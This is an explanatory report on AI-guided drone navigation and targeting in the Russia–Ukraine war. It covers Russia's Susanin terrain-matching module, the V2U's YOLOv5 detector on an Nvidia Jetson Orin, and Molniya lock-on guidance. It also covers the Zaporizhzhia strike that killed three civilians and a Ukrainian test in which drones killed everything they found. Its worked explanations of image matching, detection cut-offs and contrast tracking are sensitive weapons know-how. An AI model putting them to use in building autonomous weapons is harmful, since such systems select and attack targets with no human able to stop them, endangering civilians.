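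A rough calculation shows how long image matching would take on an i386. If a camera picture is reduced to 100 by 100 pixels, with each pixel covering 5 metres, and the position is uncertain by 500 metres in each direction, the software has to try about 40,000 placements. Each placement requires multiplying 10,000 pairs of pixels, which makes 400 million multiplications in total. If each one takes 20 clock cycles, including the steps around it, the search lasts more than five minutes, during which a cruise missile flies tens of kilometres.

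Engineers can greatly shorten the search by reducing each pixel to black or white, so that the processor compares 32 at once, or by searching a coarse copy of the map first. They can also limit matching to a few checkpoints along the route. The Kh-101 may have a separate circuit for the matching, in which case the i386 would only have to combine the results.

Molfar and AIN say a computer of the Raspberry Pi 4 class is now enough, with a 1.5 to 1.8 gigahertz processor and 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory. Its clock is 60 to 72 times as fast as the i386's. The Raspberry Pi 4 also has four cores, each of which can do several multiplications per cycle, so it could finish the full search in well under a second without any of these shortcuts.

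The growth in memory may matter just as much. At 1 metre and one byte per pixel, 32 megabytes can store 32 square kilometres of ground, enough for a few dozen small checkpoints. At the same resolution, 4 gigabytes can store 4,000 square kilometres, or a strip 4 kilometres wide along a 1,000-kilometre route.

The weapon has also become much cheaper. Loh gives estimated prices of 2.4 million dollars for a Kh-101 and about 50,000 dollars for the drones that now use similar navigation. The Kh-101 costs more mostly because it is a larger and more capable missile, not because of its computer. But the computer's size matters on a small drone, because a 20-kilogram control unit would take up much of the payload that a credit-card-sized computer leaves free.

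### The Susanin module

The drone version, called Susanin, is a small cylinder with a downward-facing camera. Citing military channels, Yesina (2026) reported in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta on 27 September that the Geran-5 carried it, and likened it to Otblesk-U. Ukraine's military intelligence service described it on 5 October as an "electro-optical correlation" system, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. DSMAC also used correlation as its basic method, so Susanin may not contain a neural network.

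Russia had already tried the idea on other drones. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (March 2025) reported that Russian forces were guiding attack drones by optical navigation. According to NV, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote on Telegram that Russia had used similar systems on the smaller Lancet, V2U and Molniya. Molfar and AIN say the Molniya's version is based on Susanin itself.

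The clearest evidence about the hardware comes from the Geran-5 K5-K, a shortened Geran-5 that Russia began using in late September 2026. Its Susanin runs on a Coke Pi, a Chinese alternative to the Raspberry Pi, according to Militarnyi's *Range of Up to 1,000 km* (2026), which cites Ukrainian intelligence. The drone has a range of up to 1,000 kilometres, can climb to 6 kilometres and carries a 90-kilogram warhead.

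Susanin works alongside the drone's other navigation systems, according to the Russian Telegram channel that Kryzhanivska cites. When the drone has a satellite position, the software has a smaller area to search for a match. If the software finds no reliable match at a checkpoint, the drone uses its inertial sensors to fly to the next one. A single patch of cloud may therefore reduce the drone's accuracy without ending the mission.

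A long stretch without matches is more serious. Fog, heavy rain and haze hide the ground. Water, snowfields, steppe and desert have too few landmarks, so planners treat them as dead zones and place checkpoints only at their edges or not at all. In hilly country, shadows make landmarks harder to identify, and Susanin is mainly a backup there. Flooding, felled forests or new buildings can make the stored images outdated.

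Kyrylo Liukov, who heads drone technology at the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, told Loh that a drone's height and speed must also suit each other. At 100 metres, each pixel of the camera in the earlier example covers 20 centimetres. A drone flying at 450 kilometres an hour moves 1.25 metres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears the picture across six pixels. Flying higher removes the smear but loses detail and makes clouds more likely to block the view.

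How well Susanin works at night is less clear. Kryzhanivska describes it as a mainly daytime system, but the K5-K has a dual-band camera, which may mean that it also records infrared. Stanovych reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president has warned that the country may have to darken its roads if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. Lit roads form a pattern that a camera can pick out in the dark. Night attacks are therefore possible, but they would probably be less accurate, because night images are harder to match with daytime images than other daytime images are.

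Russian sources claim that Susanin is accurate to within a few metres, according to Kryzhanivska. They offer no test results, and such accuracy is hard to achieve. To hit within 5 metres of its aim point, a drone must keep the combined error from the last match, the stored map and the drift since that match below 5 metres. At 1% drift, flying 500 metres after the last match would alone add 5 metres of error. But Kryzhanivska reports a correction just before the target, and good inertial sensors drift very little in a few seconds. Accuracy of a few metres is therefore believable in clear daylight over a town for which the drone has recent images, but it shouldn't be taken as typical.

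Beskrestnov expects Russia to develop such systems further in 2027 for medium- and long-range drones, and thinks cheap cruise missiles may use them on a large scale.

### Ukraine's long-range drones

Ukraine has the same problem, because its long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Ukrainian officials refused to discuss the technology with CSIS, but an industry representative said that some of the more advanced drones compare their sensor readings with satellite and terrain data loaded before launch. A route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints so that the drone can avoid air defences. On a 1,250-kilometre flight, the waypoints would be less than 1.25 kilometres apart on average.

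The best-known of these drones is the Lyutyi, which CSIS credits with up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. From interviews held around 2024, CSIS found that the drone could fly parts of its route by itself but that its final approach was mainly manual.

It is not obvious how an operator could steer a drone more than 1,250 kilometres away, and Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain it. One Lyutyi operator told CSIS that the drone has to approach its target against the wind and avoid pipes and other structures, often without an optical channel. CSIS takes this as a sign of manual control, but an operator without a picture cannot steer around a pipe by eye. The operator may have been correcting the course from position data, or the drone may have been following a path planned in advance.

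Ukrainian manufacturers have had more options since then. If The Fourth Law's software for deep-strike drones includes lock-on, an operator with a working video link could mark part of a refinery and let the software steer the drone on its final approach.

### The work done before launch

The same Lyutyi operator usually receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by analysts and intelligence officers whom the operator never meets. The plan describes the flight minute by minute and includes satellite images, radar data and the positions of air defences.

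Susanin also needs preparation, and according to Kryzhanivska, its reference data depend on the terrain. For cities, the system uses detailed images with straight lines and sharp contrasts, while for plains it uses roads, power lines and riverbeds. For a route across mixed terrain, planners have to choose places the software will recognise, close enough together that the drone doesn't drift out of the search area between them.

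Terrain images are easy to get, and Beskrestnov says that ordinary ones from Google are enough for basic orientation. Greater accuracy requires newer and more precisely located images, and h.ua reports that Russian drones photograph Ukrainian territory almost every day. Fresh photographs would help Russian planners account for changes such as flooded fields and new buildings.

Such a small computer is enough largely because of this preparation. People on the ground choose the target, the route and the places to check in advance, with as much time and computing as they need, so the drone only has to compare a picture with a small piece of a map. For the same reason, Liukov says, Susanin is useful mainly for planned attacks on stationary targets and cannot help a drone find a moving armoured vehicle or a mobile launcher.

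## The V2U: a drone that selects its own targets

A drone that attacks vehicles has to find its target after launch, because vehicles move. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the Russian V2U can do this without a pilot.

The V2U is a loitering munition. Ukrainian intelligence first spotted it in September 2024 at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan, and its developer is unclear, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Most public information about it comes from wreckage and Ukrainian officials.

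The V2U is a small electric aircraft with a wingspan of 1.2 metres. It can carry up to 3.5 kilograms and cruises at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which draws on the Ukrainian analysis. The warhead weighs up to 3 kilograms, according to CSIS's April 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

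The V2U's published speed of 60 kilometres an hour and endurance of one hour give it a range of 60 kilometres, the top of CSIS's estimate of 40 to 60. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* gives 80 kilometres, which doesn't fit those figures. A version with a petrol engine can fly 100 kilometres or more.

The drone has a camera with a Sony sensor, a laser that measures the distance to the ground, and a single satellite receiver. Ukrainian intelligence takes the single receiver as a sign that Russia is moving away from satellite navigation, and assumes that the drone uses terrain matching instead. The laser may help with this. Analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* that a drone in low, level flight can match the changing height of the ground against a stored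 map. The Tomahawk cruise missile used the same method, called TERCOM.

The computer is a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module that runs AI models on the drone itself. It sits on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. Ukrainian intelligence identifies the board as an A203 and CSIS as an A603. They may have examined different batches, or one may be wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to what the drone can do, because the board only connects the module to the drone's other parts.

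Russian engineers also made a reconnaissance version, replacing the warhead with extra batteries and adding a parachute so that the drone can land and fly again. CSIS reports that recovered software points to a courier version as well.

### How the software finds a target

CSIS reports that the V2U runs a trained YOLOv5, an open-source object detector that the company Ultralytics released in 2020. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") finds and classifies objects in a single pass through the network, while many older detectors first proposed regions that might contain an object and then classified each one separately. The single pass makes YOLO fast enough for live video on a small computer.

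At its usual setting, YOLOv5 scales the frame to 640 by 640 pixels and lays three grids over it, with 80, 40 and 20 cells on each side. The finest grid works best for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. The network proposes three boxes for every cell, which makes 25,200 boxes per frame. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a score for whether it contains an object, and a score for every class in the training data.

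The program multiplies the object score by the class score to get a box's confidence. A box that scores 0.8 for containing an object and 0.9 for "truck" has a confidence of 0.72. The share of such boxes that really contain trucks may not be 72%, and someone would have to check the scores against labelled footage from similar flights to find it.

Nearly all of the 25,200 boxes score close to zero. The program deletes every box that scores below a confidence cut-off the developer sets. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so the program keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any that largely overlap it.

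Suppose the network finds five objects in a frame of a country road:

| What is really there | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in a field | tank | 0.91 |
| Military truck on the road | truck | 0.72 |
| Tractor with a trailer | truck | 0.58 |
| Military truck under netting | truck | 0.42 |
| Roadside shed | truck | 0.31 |

With a cut-off of 0.65, the program reports the tank and the truck on the road but misses the truck under the netting. At 0.4, it reports all three military vehicles but also the tractor, and at 0.3 it adds the shed. No cut-off gives the three military vehicles without the tractor, because the tractor scores higher than the hidden truck. Only a better network or a better picture could make the hidden truck score higher than the tractor.

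If a pilot is watching, a low cut-off is usually sensible, because the pilot can dismiss a wrong box at a glance. A drone that attacks by itself may attack whatever is in the wrong box, such as a shed or a farmer. A high cut-off reduces this risk, but more drones then fly until their batteries run out without finding a target.

Long searches make false detections more likely. A drone that checks 10 frames a second for an hour checks 36,000 frames. If the detector wrongly reports a truck in one frame out of 10,000, this will happen three or four times per flight. The program can ignore a detection that appears in only one frame, but a tractor may look like a truck in every frame.

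Several boxes may remain after the cut-off, so the program needs a rule for picking one, such as the box with the highest confidence, the nearest object or the highest-ranked class. This rule makes the target selection automatic. Public analyses of the V2U don't describe its rule or its cut-off.

YOLOv5 classifies objects, and it can't detect motion without extra software because it analyses each frame separately. This conflicts with CSIS's description of the software, which says that the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by "contrast, shape, and motion rather than semantic classification". CSIS uses similar terms for the simpler lock-on guidance of the Molniya, where they make sense.

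The two claims could both be true. The V2U may use YOLOv5 to find an object and a separate tracker to follow it, or its developers may have trained the network on one broad class, such as "vehicle". How the drone selects targets matters for civilians, because a drone that attacks anything with the contrast and movement of a vehicle isn't designed to tell a tank from a bus.

In a second account, the drone compares what it sees with stored pictures of targets. UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* reports that the V2U's drive holds over 100 gigabytes of visual information, which could allow the drone to classify and select targets. A trained YOLOv5 model needs no stored pictures and takes up well under 1 gigabyte, so the drive probably holds mostly terrain images. At 30 centimetres per pixel and one byte per pixel, images of all the ground within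 60 kilometres of the launch point would fill about 125 gigabytes.

### Tanks and civilian cars

Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for the V2U to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look very different from anything else it is likely to encounter. A tank has tracks, a turret and a long barrel, and few civilian objects have all three.

Soldiers in civilian cars are much harder to identify. Both armies rely on civilian vehicles for a lot of their transport to and from the front. From above, a pickup carrying four soldiers looks the same as one carrying four farmers. More training images or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the picture doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. Calibre Defence says the drone would have to see soldiers in uniform getting into the vehicle.

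Beskrestnov says Russian AI can recognise a soldier by his weapon, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, 2026). This is plausible only at short range or with a narrow lens. In the 720-pixel picture from the TFL-1 examples, a 90-centimetre rifle is about 6 pixels long at 50 metres and 3 at 100 metres. At that size it is hard to tell from a spade, and a rifle inside a car isn't visible at all.

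The V2U could recognise armoured vehicles best, but Calibre Defence points out that these mostly stay away from the front line. The developers therefore have a reason to train the network on ordinary vehicles, even though most of these may be civilian.

Even a good detector wrongly flags many civilian vehicles when civilian traffic is common. Suppose 100 vehicles pass along a road and 5 of them are military. The detector flags 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 military vehicles and 4.75 civilian ones. It classifies about 95% of all the vehicles correctly, but more than half of those it flags are civilian.

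Molfar and AIN argue that the number of drones would make up for even a 25% error rate. This is true for an attacker who only counts drones. If one attack in four goes to the wrong target, each correct hit costs a third more, which the attacker can afford if the drones are cheap. But it is a poor argument that the weapon is accurate enough to use near civilians.

### What the missing modem shows

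In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said the V2U's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that the drone had an LTE mobile modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. A pilot could therefore also steer it as an FPV drone over Ukraine's mobile network. No one could tell from the hardware alone whether the pilot or the software had selected the target on a particular flight.

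In September 2025 Beskrestnov reported wreckage from at least three V2Us without a modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Earlier models carried the modem under a cover on top of the drone. CSIS dates the change slightly later, saying that V2Us from June and July 2025 had modems, while those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

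Without a radio link, nobody can steer the drone or call off its attack, and a jammer has no control signal to block. But the lack of a link doesn't prove that the software selects the target, because a drone can also fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. That takes only a decades-old kind of autopilot. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) makes this point about the Molniya and adds that such a drone wouldn't need a Jetson.

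The V2U could still use the Jetson for navigation, but Russia's Susanin module matches terrain on a much simpler computer, so a Jetson would be more than the drone needs for that. If CSIS is right that the V2U also runs YOLOv5, its software almost certainly looks for objects as well as landmarks.

Even if the drone carries a detector, a person could choose a particular depot before launch. The drone could then navigate there using its terrain images and use the detector only to aim at the building. DroneXL, relaying New York Times reporting, says that on some V2U flights the software did only last-mile targeting after a human had picked the objective, while on others Russia was testing self-targeting. Whether a V2U is an autonomous weapon can therefore vary from flight to flight.

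At least one V2U has a radio link again. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* shows a modem that Beskrestnov photographed in February 2026. In a mesh network, each drone relays signals for the others, so a pilot can control a distant drone in real time. The find suggests that Russia was flying versions with and without a link, although CSIS calls the removal of the LTE modem a "clear transition" to fully autonomous operation.

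The sample is small too. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2U sorties a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. Three drones without modems show that this version exists, but not how common it is.

When the V2U selects its own target, a person has already chosen the area and the type of target, and the software chooses the particular object to attack. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) summarises an interview in which Beskrestnov described the instruction to such a drone: fly in this direction and attack the first warehouse you see, which looks like this. A drone used this way meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, because nobody has to approve the attack after launch.

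### Do V2Us fly as a swarm?

CSIS goes further and credits V2Us with elements of swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves. It reports that they fly in formations of six or seven at staggered heights, and that if air defences shoot one down, the others evade and then regroup.

In the best-known case, from May 2025, seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and reportedly dived at cars and people in the marketplace, according to Beskrestnov, whose posts Calibre Defence relays. CSIS describes a case from the same month that is almost certainly this one. It says the seven drones left a planned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians, began to circle on their own and then made coordinated attacks.

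The incident is weak evidence of swarming. V2Us from June and July still had modems, so the seven drones in May probably did too, and pilots may have steered them. Drones launched one after another with the same route and waiting point would also end up in a circle. People on the ground could see the circle and the dives but couldn't tell whether the drones had deviated from a planned mission.

The drones would also need a way to coordinate without constant radio contact. One of the seven had colourful markings on its wings, which Beskrestnov thinks let the drones recognise each other. CSIS suggests the same but calls this interpretation "inferential" and says it cannot be confirmed with certainty. The markings could equally help Russian troops or test crews tell the drones apart.

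Visual recognition is possible, but only at close range. In the same 720-pixel picture, a 1.2-metre wing is about 22 pixels wide at 20 metres and 9 pixels wide at 50 metres. A sharper camera would extend this range. The staggered heights are consistent with visual recognition, because the camera of a drone flying level behind another captures the wing edge-on, with little of its paint visible.

The reported reaction to losses would be stronger evidence. Drones following only a preplanned route couldn't scatter after one is shot down and then form up again, although pilots with a link could make them do so. Software recovered from the wreckage would be better evidence still if it included a network trained to recognise the markings. Until someone publishes such a find, the more likely explanation is that the groups were following a shared plan or pilots' commands.

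In the same study, CSIS is more sceptical about Kronshtadt, another Russian company, which has promoted drone swarms since 2021. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had used them, and its contacts in the Ukrainian military could not confirm any use. The evidence for V2U groups is stronger because people have seen them.

### From the findings of 2025 to the reports of 2026

Two think tanks found in 2025 that drones were not yet fully autonomous. In its study of Ukraine, CSIS concluded that AI was improving certain functions without making whole systems autonomous. ISW found in June that drones with machine learning still generally needed some communication with the operator and a person to identify a target or retrain the model.

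CSIS's finding was about Ukrainian systems, so the later V2U wreckage doesn't contradict it. ISW looked at both armies, and its description fitted the V2Us of that month, which had modems. V2Us without modems are an exception to what ISW said about communication, but its point about retraining still holds. By April 2026 CSIS had concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

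Sources disagree on when the V2U began to select targets by itself. Ukrainian intelligence said in June 2025 that it already did. But DroneXL says that Russia had been testing self-targeting on the V2U for several months before May 2026, which points to a start in late 2025 or early 2026. Gwara Media's summary of Beskrestnov's interview also dates the start of AI control to 2026, although Beskrestnov had called the drone fully autonomous in September 2025. Russia may have had the software in 2025 but not relied on it in regular attacks.

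The interview also mentions V2Us that attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. These attacks are weak evidence that the drones selected their own targets, because a gas station doesn't move and someone could have entered its coordinates.

Experts still disagree about what to call these drones. In September 2026, weapons-technology specialist Amy McAuliffe described the drones that both countries had deployed as semi-autonomous, with fully autonomous ones still to come, but she was writing about both arsenals as a whole (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026). In November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) still listed a two-way LTE link for the V2U. Its figures match those from June 2025, so the listing is probably an old specification and not a sign that the modem has returned.

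Russia may be using the V2U partly to collect training data. Beskrestnov suspected this in May 2025 because of the number of sorties. Calibre Defence pointed out that a drone destroys its recordings when it explodes, so the Russians would have to recover the drones or receive their data some other way. A mesh modem could send the pictures during the flight, and the reconnaissance version could land by parachute with its recordings. The modem from February 2026 may therefore have been there to collect footage, even if the software was selecting the targets.

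In July 2026 Beskrestnov wrote that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network, according to DroneXL. He was commenting on an attack by a Molniya, a much cheaper drone, that carried a camera and an onboard computer but had no control antenna. Three days after that attack, another Molniya killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

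## The Molniya: from lock-on to choosing a target

The Molniya (Russian for "lightning") is a small winged drone made of foam, plywood and civilian electronics. Civilian engineers and volunteers assembled the first ones in garages, outside the state's design bureaus, and kept changing the design based on feedback from soldiers at the front. CSIS dates the first reports of its use in combat to May 2024.

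Hundreds of Russian volunteer projects began like this, but the Molniya also received state money for mass production. The company overseeing the work, Sudoplatov, shares its name with a volunteer battalion in occupied Donetsk. The defence ministry set up a drone centre at the battalion's base in late 2023. According to ISW, the centre reportedly produced cheap, ineffective drones that Ukraine could easily jam. The Molniya's designers dealt with jamming by including automatic guidance early on.

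The Molniya-1 carries several kilograms over 30 to 40 kilometres and crashes into its target. The Molniya-2 has two engines, carries more and flies up to 80 kilometres. The Molniya-2R is a reconnaissance version with a stronger onboard computer and a satellite link, reportedly through Starlink. Since at least August 2025, Russia has also used Molniya variants to carry other drones within reach of supply routes behind the Ukrainian front, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

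At these distances, a pilot on the ground can lose contact with the drone even without jamming, because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. With a 10-metre antenna on flat ground, the pilot loses contact with a drone 40 kilometres away once it drops below about 45 metres, and with one 80 kilometres away below about 260 metres. A Molniya diving at a distant truck therefore loses its direct link before it hits. Relay aircraft and satellite links avoid this, but they cost money.

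### Following a patch of contrast

Every mass-produced Molniya now comes with basic terminal guidance, according to CSIS. As with the TFL-1, the operator marks a target in the picture, and the drone can finish the attack alone if the link fails. The software detects contrast and movement but doesn't classify the object it follows.

CSIS doesn't describe the program in more detail, but contrast trackers usually work in similar ways. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a dark truck (60) is driving along a pale road (180). The software finds the area around the operator's mark that is much darker than its surroundings and steers towards its centre. In the next frame, it looks nearby for a dark area of about the same size.

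Movement helps separate the truck from other dark objects. The whole picture shifts as the drone flies, so the software first measures and removes this shift. A bush or a crater then stays in place, while the truck keeps moving.

If the truck drives under trees, where the ground has a brightness of 70, the contrast drops from 120 to 10 and the software can easily lose it. If the truck stops beside a burnt-out car, the picture contains two dark, motionless patches, and the program has no way to distinguish the working truck from the wreck.

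This simplicity suits a very cheap drone. An optical fibre would also protect the Molniya from jamming, but the cable's weight would leave less capacity for explosive or batteries. Winged drones may be easier to guide than quadcopters. According to ISW, the Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" in May 2025 also said that terminal guidance normally worked on winged drones flying longer distances. One reason may be that a winged drone doesn't have to tilt its camera down to speed up.

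### The 50,000-dollar Lancet

When the Molniya appeared, Russia already had a loitering munition with lock-on, ZALA Aero's Lancet-3, which received machine vision in mid to late 2023. A Lancet costs about $50,000, while the first Molniya reportedly cost about $300. A Molniya with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000.

CSIS reports about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches and roughly 400 Lancet launches in September 2025. The 400 Lancets would have cost about $20 million. CSIS gives no separate price for the Molniya-2, but even at $5,000 each, the 2,200 would have cost $11 million.

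The cheaper drone can also miss far more often and still match the Lancet's cost per hit. If four out of five Lancets hit, each hit costs 62,500 dollars. A 5,000-dollar Molniya reaches the same cost per hit if 8% of launches hit, and a 300-dollar one if about 0.5% do. This leaves out the crews' time and any difference in damage per hit, but the gap is so large that the Lancet would need a very clear technical advantage to justify its price.

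Early reports on the Lancet's guidance don't suggest such an advantage. According to ISW, the lock-on mode reportedly had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024, when a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none going after a camouflaged target. In February 2024 Western experts questioned how automated the drone was and whether it could reliably recognise objects. Russian developers were also working on fibre-optic drones, and ISW thinks they did so to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

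ZALA has since improved the Lancet's sensors and reportedly retrained its networks on larger and better datasets. According to accounts CSIS collected, the Lancet can now strike weak points on many types of vehicle and hit fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian Magura V7 naval drone. Ukrainian technical specialists who studied footage of that strike told CSIS they doubt the final approach was autonomous, because the flight path looked more like manual steering.

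The specialists, who are on the other side of the war, based this judgement on a video, but it fits how Russia uses the Lancet. A reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, a ground station selects one, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and pictures.

One Lancet operator described an AI function called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS connects it with IRRA, ZALA's software for civilian drones, which detects faults in energy infrastructure and the edges of fires and floods. The similar name and shared manufacturer make the link plausible, but they don't show how much of the civilian software is on the weapon. The operator switches the function on during the attack, so it doesn't choose whether or what to attack.

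### Replacing the operator's mark

Lock-on starts with a box around the target, and the tracking software works the same way whether a person or a program draws that box. If a detector like the V2U's finds an object and draws the box, the drone no longer needs an operator for the attack. The airframe can stay the same, but the drone needs a stronger computer to run the detector and, if it flies without a pilot or satellite signals, another way to navigate.

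A Jetson Orin would add a few hundred dollars to the price, about as much as the whole first Molniya cost. At 600 or 800 dollars, the drone would still be far cheaper than a Lancet. It would also need no pilot within radio range, which is a considerable advantage because pilots have become prime targets.

Russia began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May 2026, after months of self-targeting trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large numbers of them over the city and warned that conventional drone detectors might not give early warning. Many detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, which a drone without a radio does not send.

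### The strike of 6 July 2026

Three days later, a group of about six Molniyas flew into Zaporizhzhia. One was heading for a petrol station that people had chosen before launch. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The report draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage of this drone and others. They concluded that the drone was flying to the station by itself and that its software would choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

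A detector helps even against a stationary target such as a petrol station, because a drone that navigates by terrain images may be 20 metres off when it arrives. That is close enough to find the station but not to hit a fuel tank a few metres long. The detector can find the tank in the camera image and correct the remaining error, as a pilot would.

Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. It is not clear why. Propane tanks are usually surrounded by civilians, but they may be convenient for a test because they are large, look much alike and stay in the same place, so the developers can easily tell whether the drone found one.

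The collision has at least two possible explanations. The drone may still have been navigating, and ordinary overhead images don't record how tall a building is. In that case, the software that chooses targets played no part in the three deaths. Or the drone may have already found a tank and started its dive, and a simple tracker steers straight at the target even if the edge of a roof is in the way. Kramer writes that the drone crashed as it "tried to navigate" toward the station, which fits the first explanation slightly better but isn't conclusive.

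### What the wreckage shows

The drone very likely had nobody steering it when it crashed, and this is the best-supported part of the account. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. An explosion could destroy an antenna, but investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and some of Russia's AI-equipped drones came down largely intact. Ukrainian air defence also picked up no radio signals from the group. As with the V2U, this evidence doesn't show how the drone would have picked its target.

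The Jetson Orin is evidence that the Molniya had more than a simple autopilot. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Times that it "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Its cost supports her view, since few designers would double the price of a drone for a computer they don't use. But the computer's presence doesn't show which programs were running on it.

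The data stored on the computer is better evidence than the computer itself. The module wasn't encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images and code in its memory. The images allowed the drone to follow landmarks, which is evidence of autonomous navigation but not much evidence about targeting. The code listed the types of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If the officials read the code correctly, the drone had software for recognising targets as well as for reaching them.

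Dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, says this code contains "target templates". A template might be a stored picture of one particular propane tank, chosen by a person in advance, which the software compares with the camera image. It might also be a general class such as "propane tank", learned from many examples, in which case the software could attack a tank that nobody had picked out.

A description by Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute fits the general class better. He called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". In virtual reality, developers can render a tank from thousands of angles, in different weather and light. The software records the tank's position in each picture, so nobody has to label the images by hand. But a network trained this way may do worse on real camera images, which have blur, dirt and clutter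 that the simulation lacks.

This evidence may not all come from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer reports that investigators found Nvidia computers in debris from this attack and others, and refers to the unencrypted chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack". Tom's Hardware likewise says modules came from both this attack and intact test drones. The Insider, however, says the computers came from the wreckage of other drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two Molniyas, and Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the article.

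Nvidia confirmed from the Times' photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but it did not confirm what software they ran. No company outside the war confirmed any other part of the hardware evidence. The rest depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, who had direct access to the debris, but Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. Publishing the code or giving an independent laboratory a copy of the memory would make their account much easier to check.

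Even a complete copy of the code might not show what happened on this flight, because the software may have been able to choose a tank but not have done so before the crash. A record of its detections during the last few seconds would show whether it did, but none is public.

Nvidia called the Jetson Orin a consumer-grade product that it sells to "students, developers and startups" for beneficial uses. It said it doesn't sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, Nvidia also said it can't track where each device goes after a sale. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any response from Russia to the investigators' findings.

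Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that attacks by autonomous drones will be harder to investigate, because there may be no operator logs or video feeds. The Zaporizhzhia case partly contradicts this, because the drone apparently carried its target list and map in readable form. A pilot-controlled drone needn't store a target list at all. Russia could encrypt the memory, which would leave investigators with only the computer itself and the absence of an antenna as evidence.

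### Was this the first autonomous killing?

Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killed civilians. Some headlines went further than she did. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leaves out that a person chose the petrol station, and *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) omits that her claim covered only Russian drones and civilian deaths.

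Even the narrow claim might be false without the word "documented". In April 2026 Bondar's think tank wrote that Russia was still using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", and it described the May 2025 attack by seven V2Us. But casualties can include the wounded, and pilots may have steered those drones. No published analysis of the drones' software links it to a particular death.

The wider claim conflicts with a New Scientist report of 10 June 2026, four weeks before the strike. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died.

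According to Dev.ua, the quadcopters were to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. People had chosen the area, but nobody chose or approved a target inside it. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

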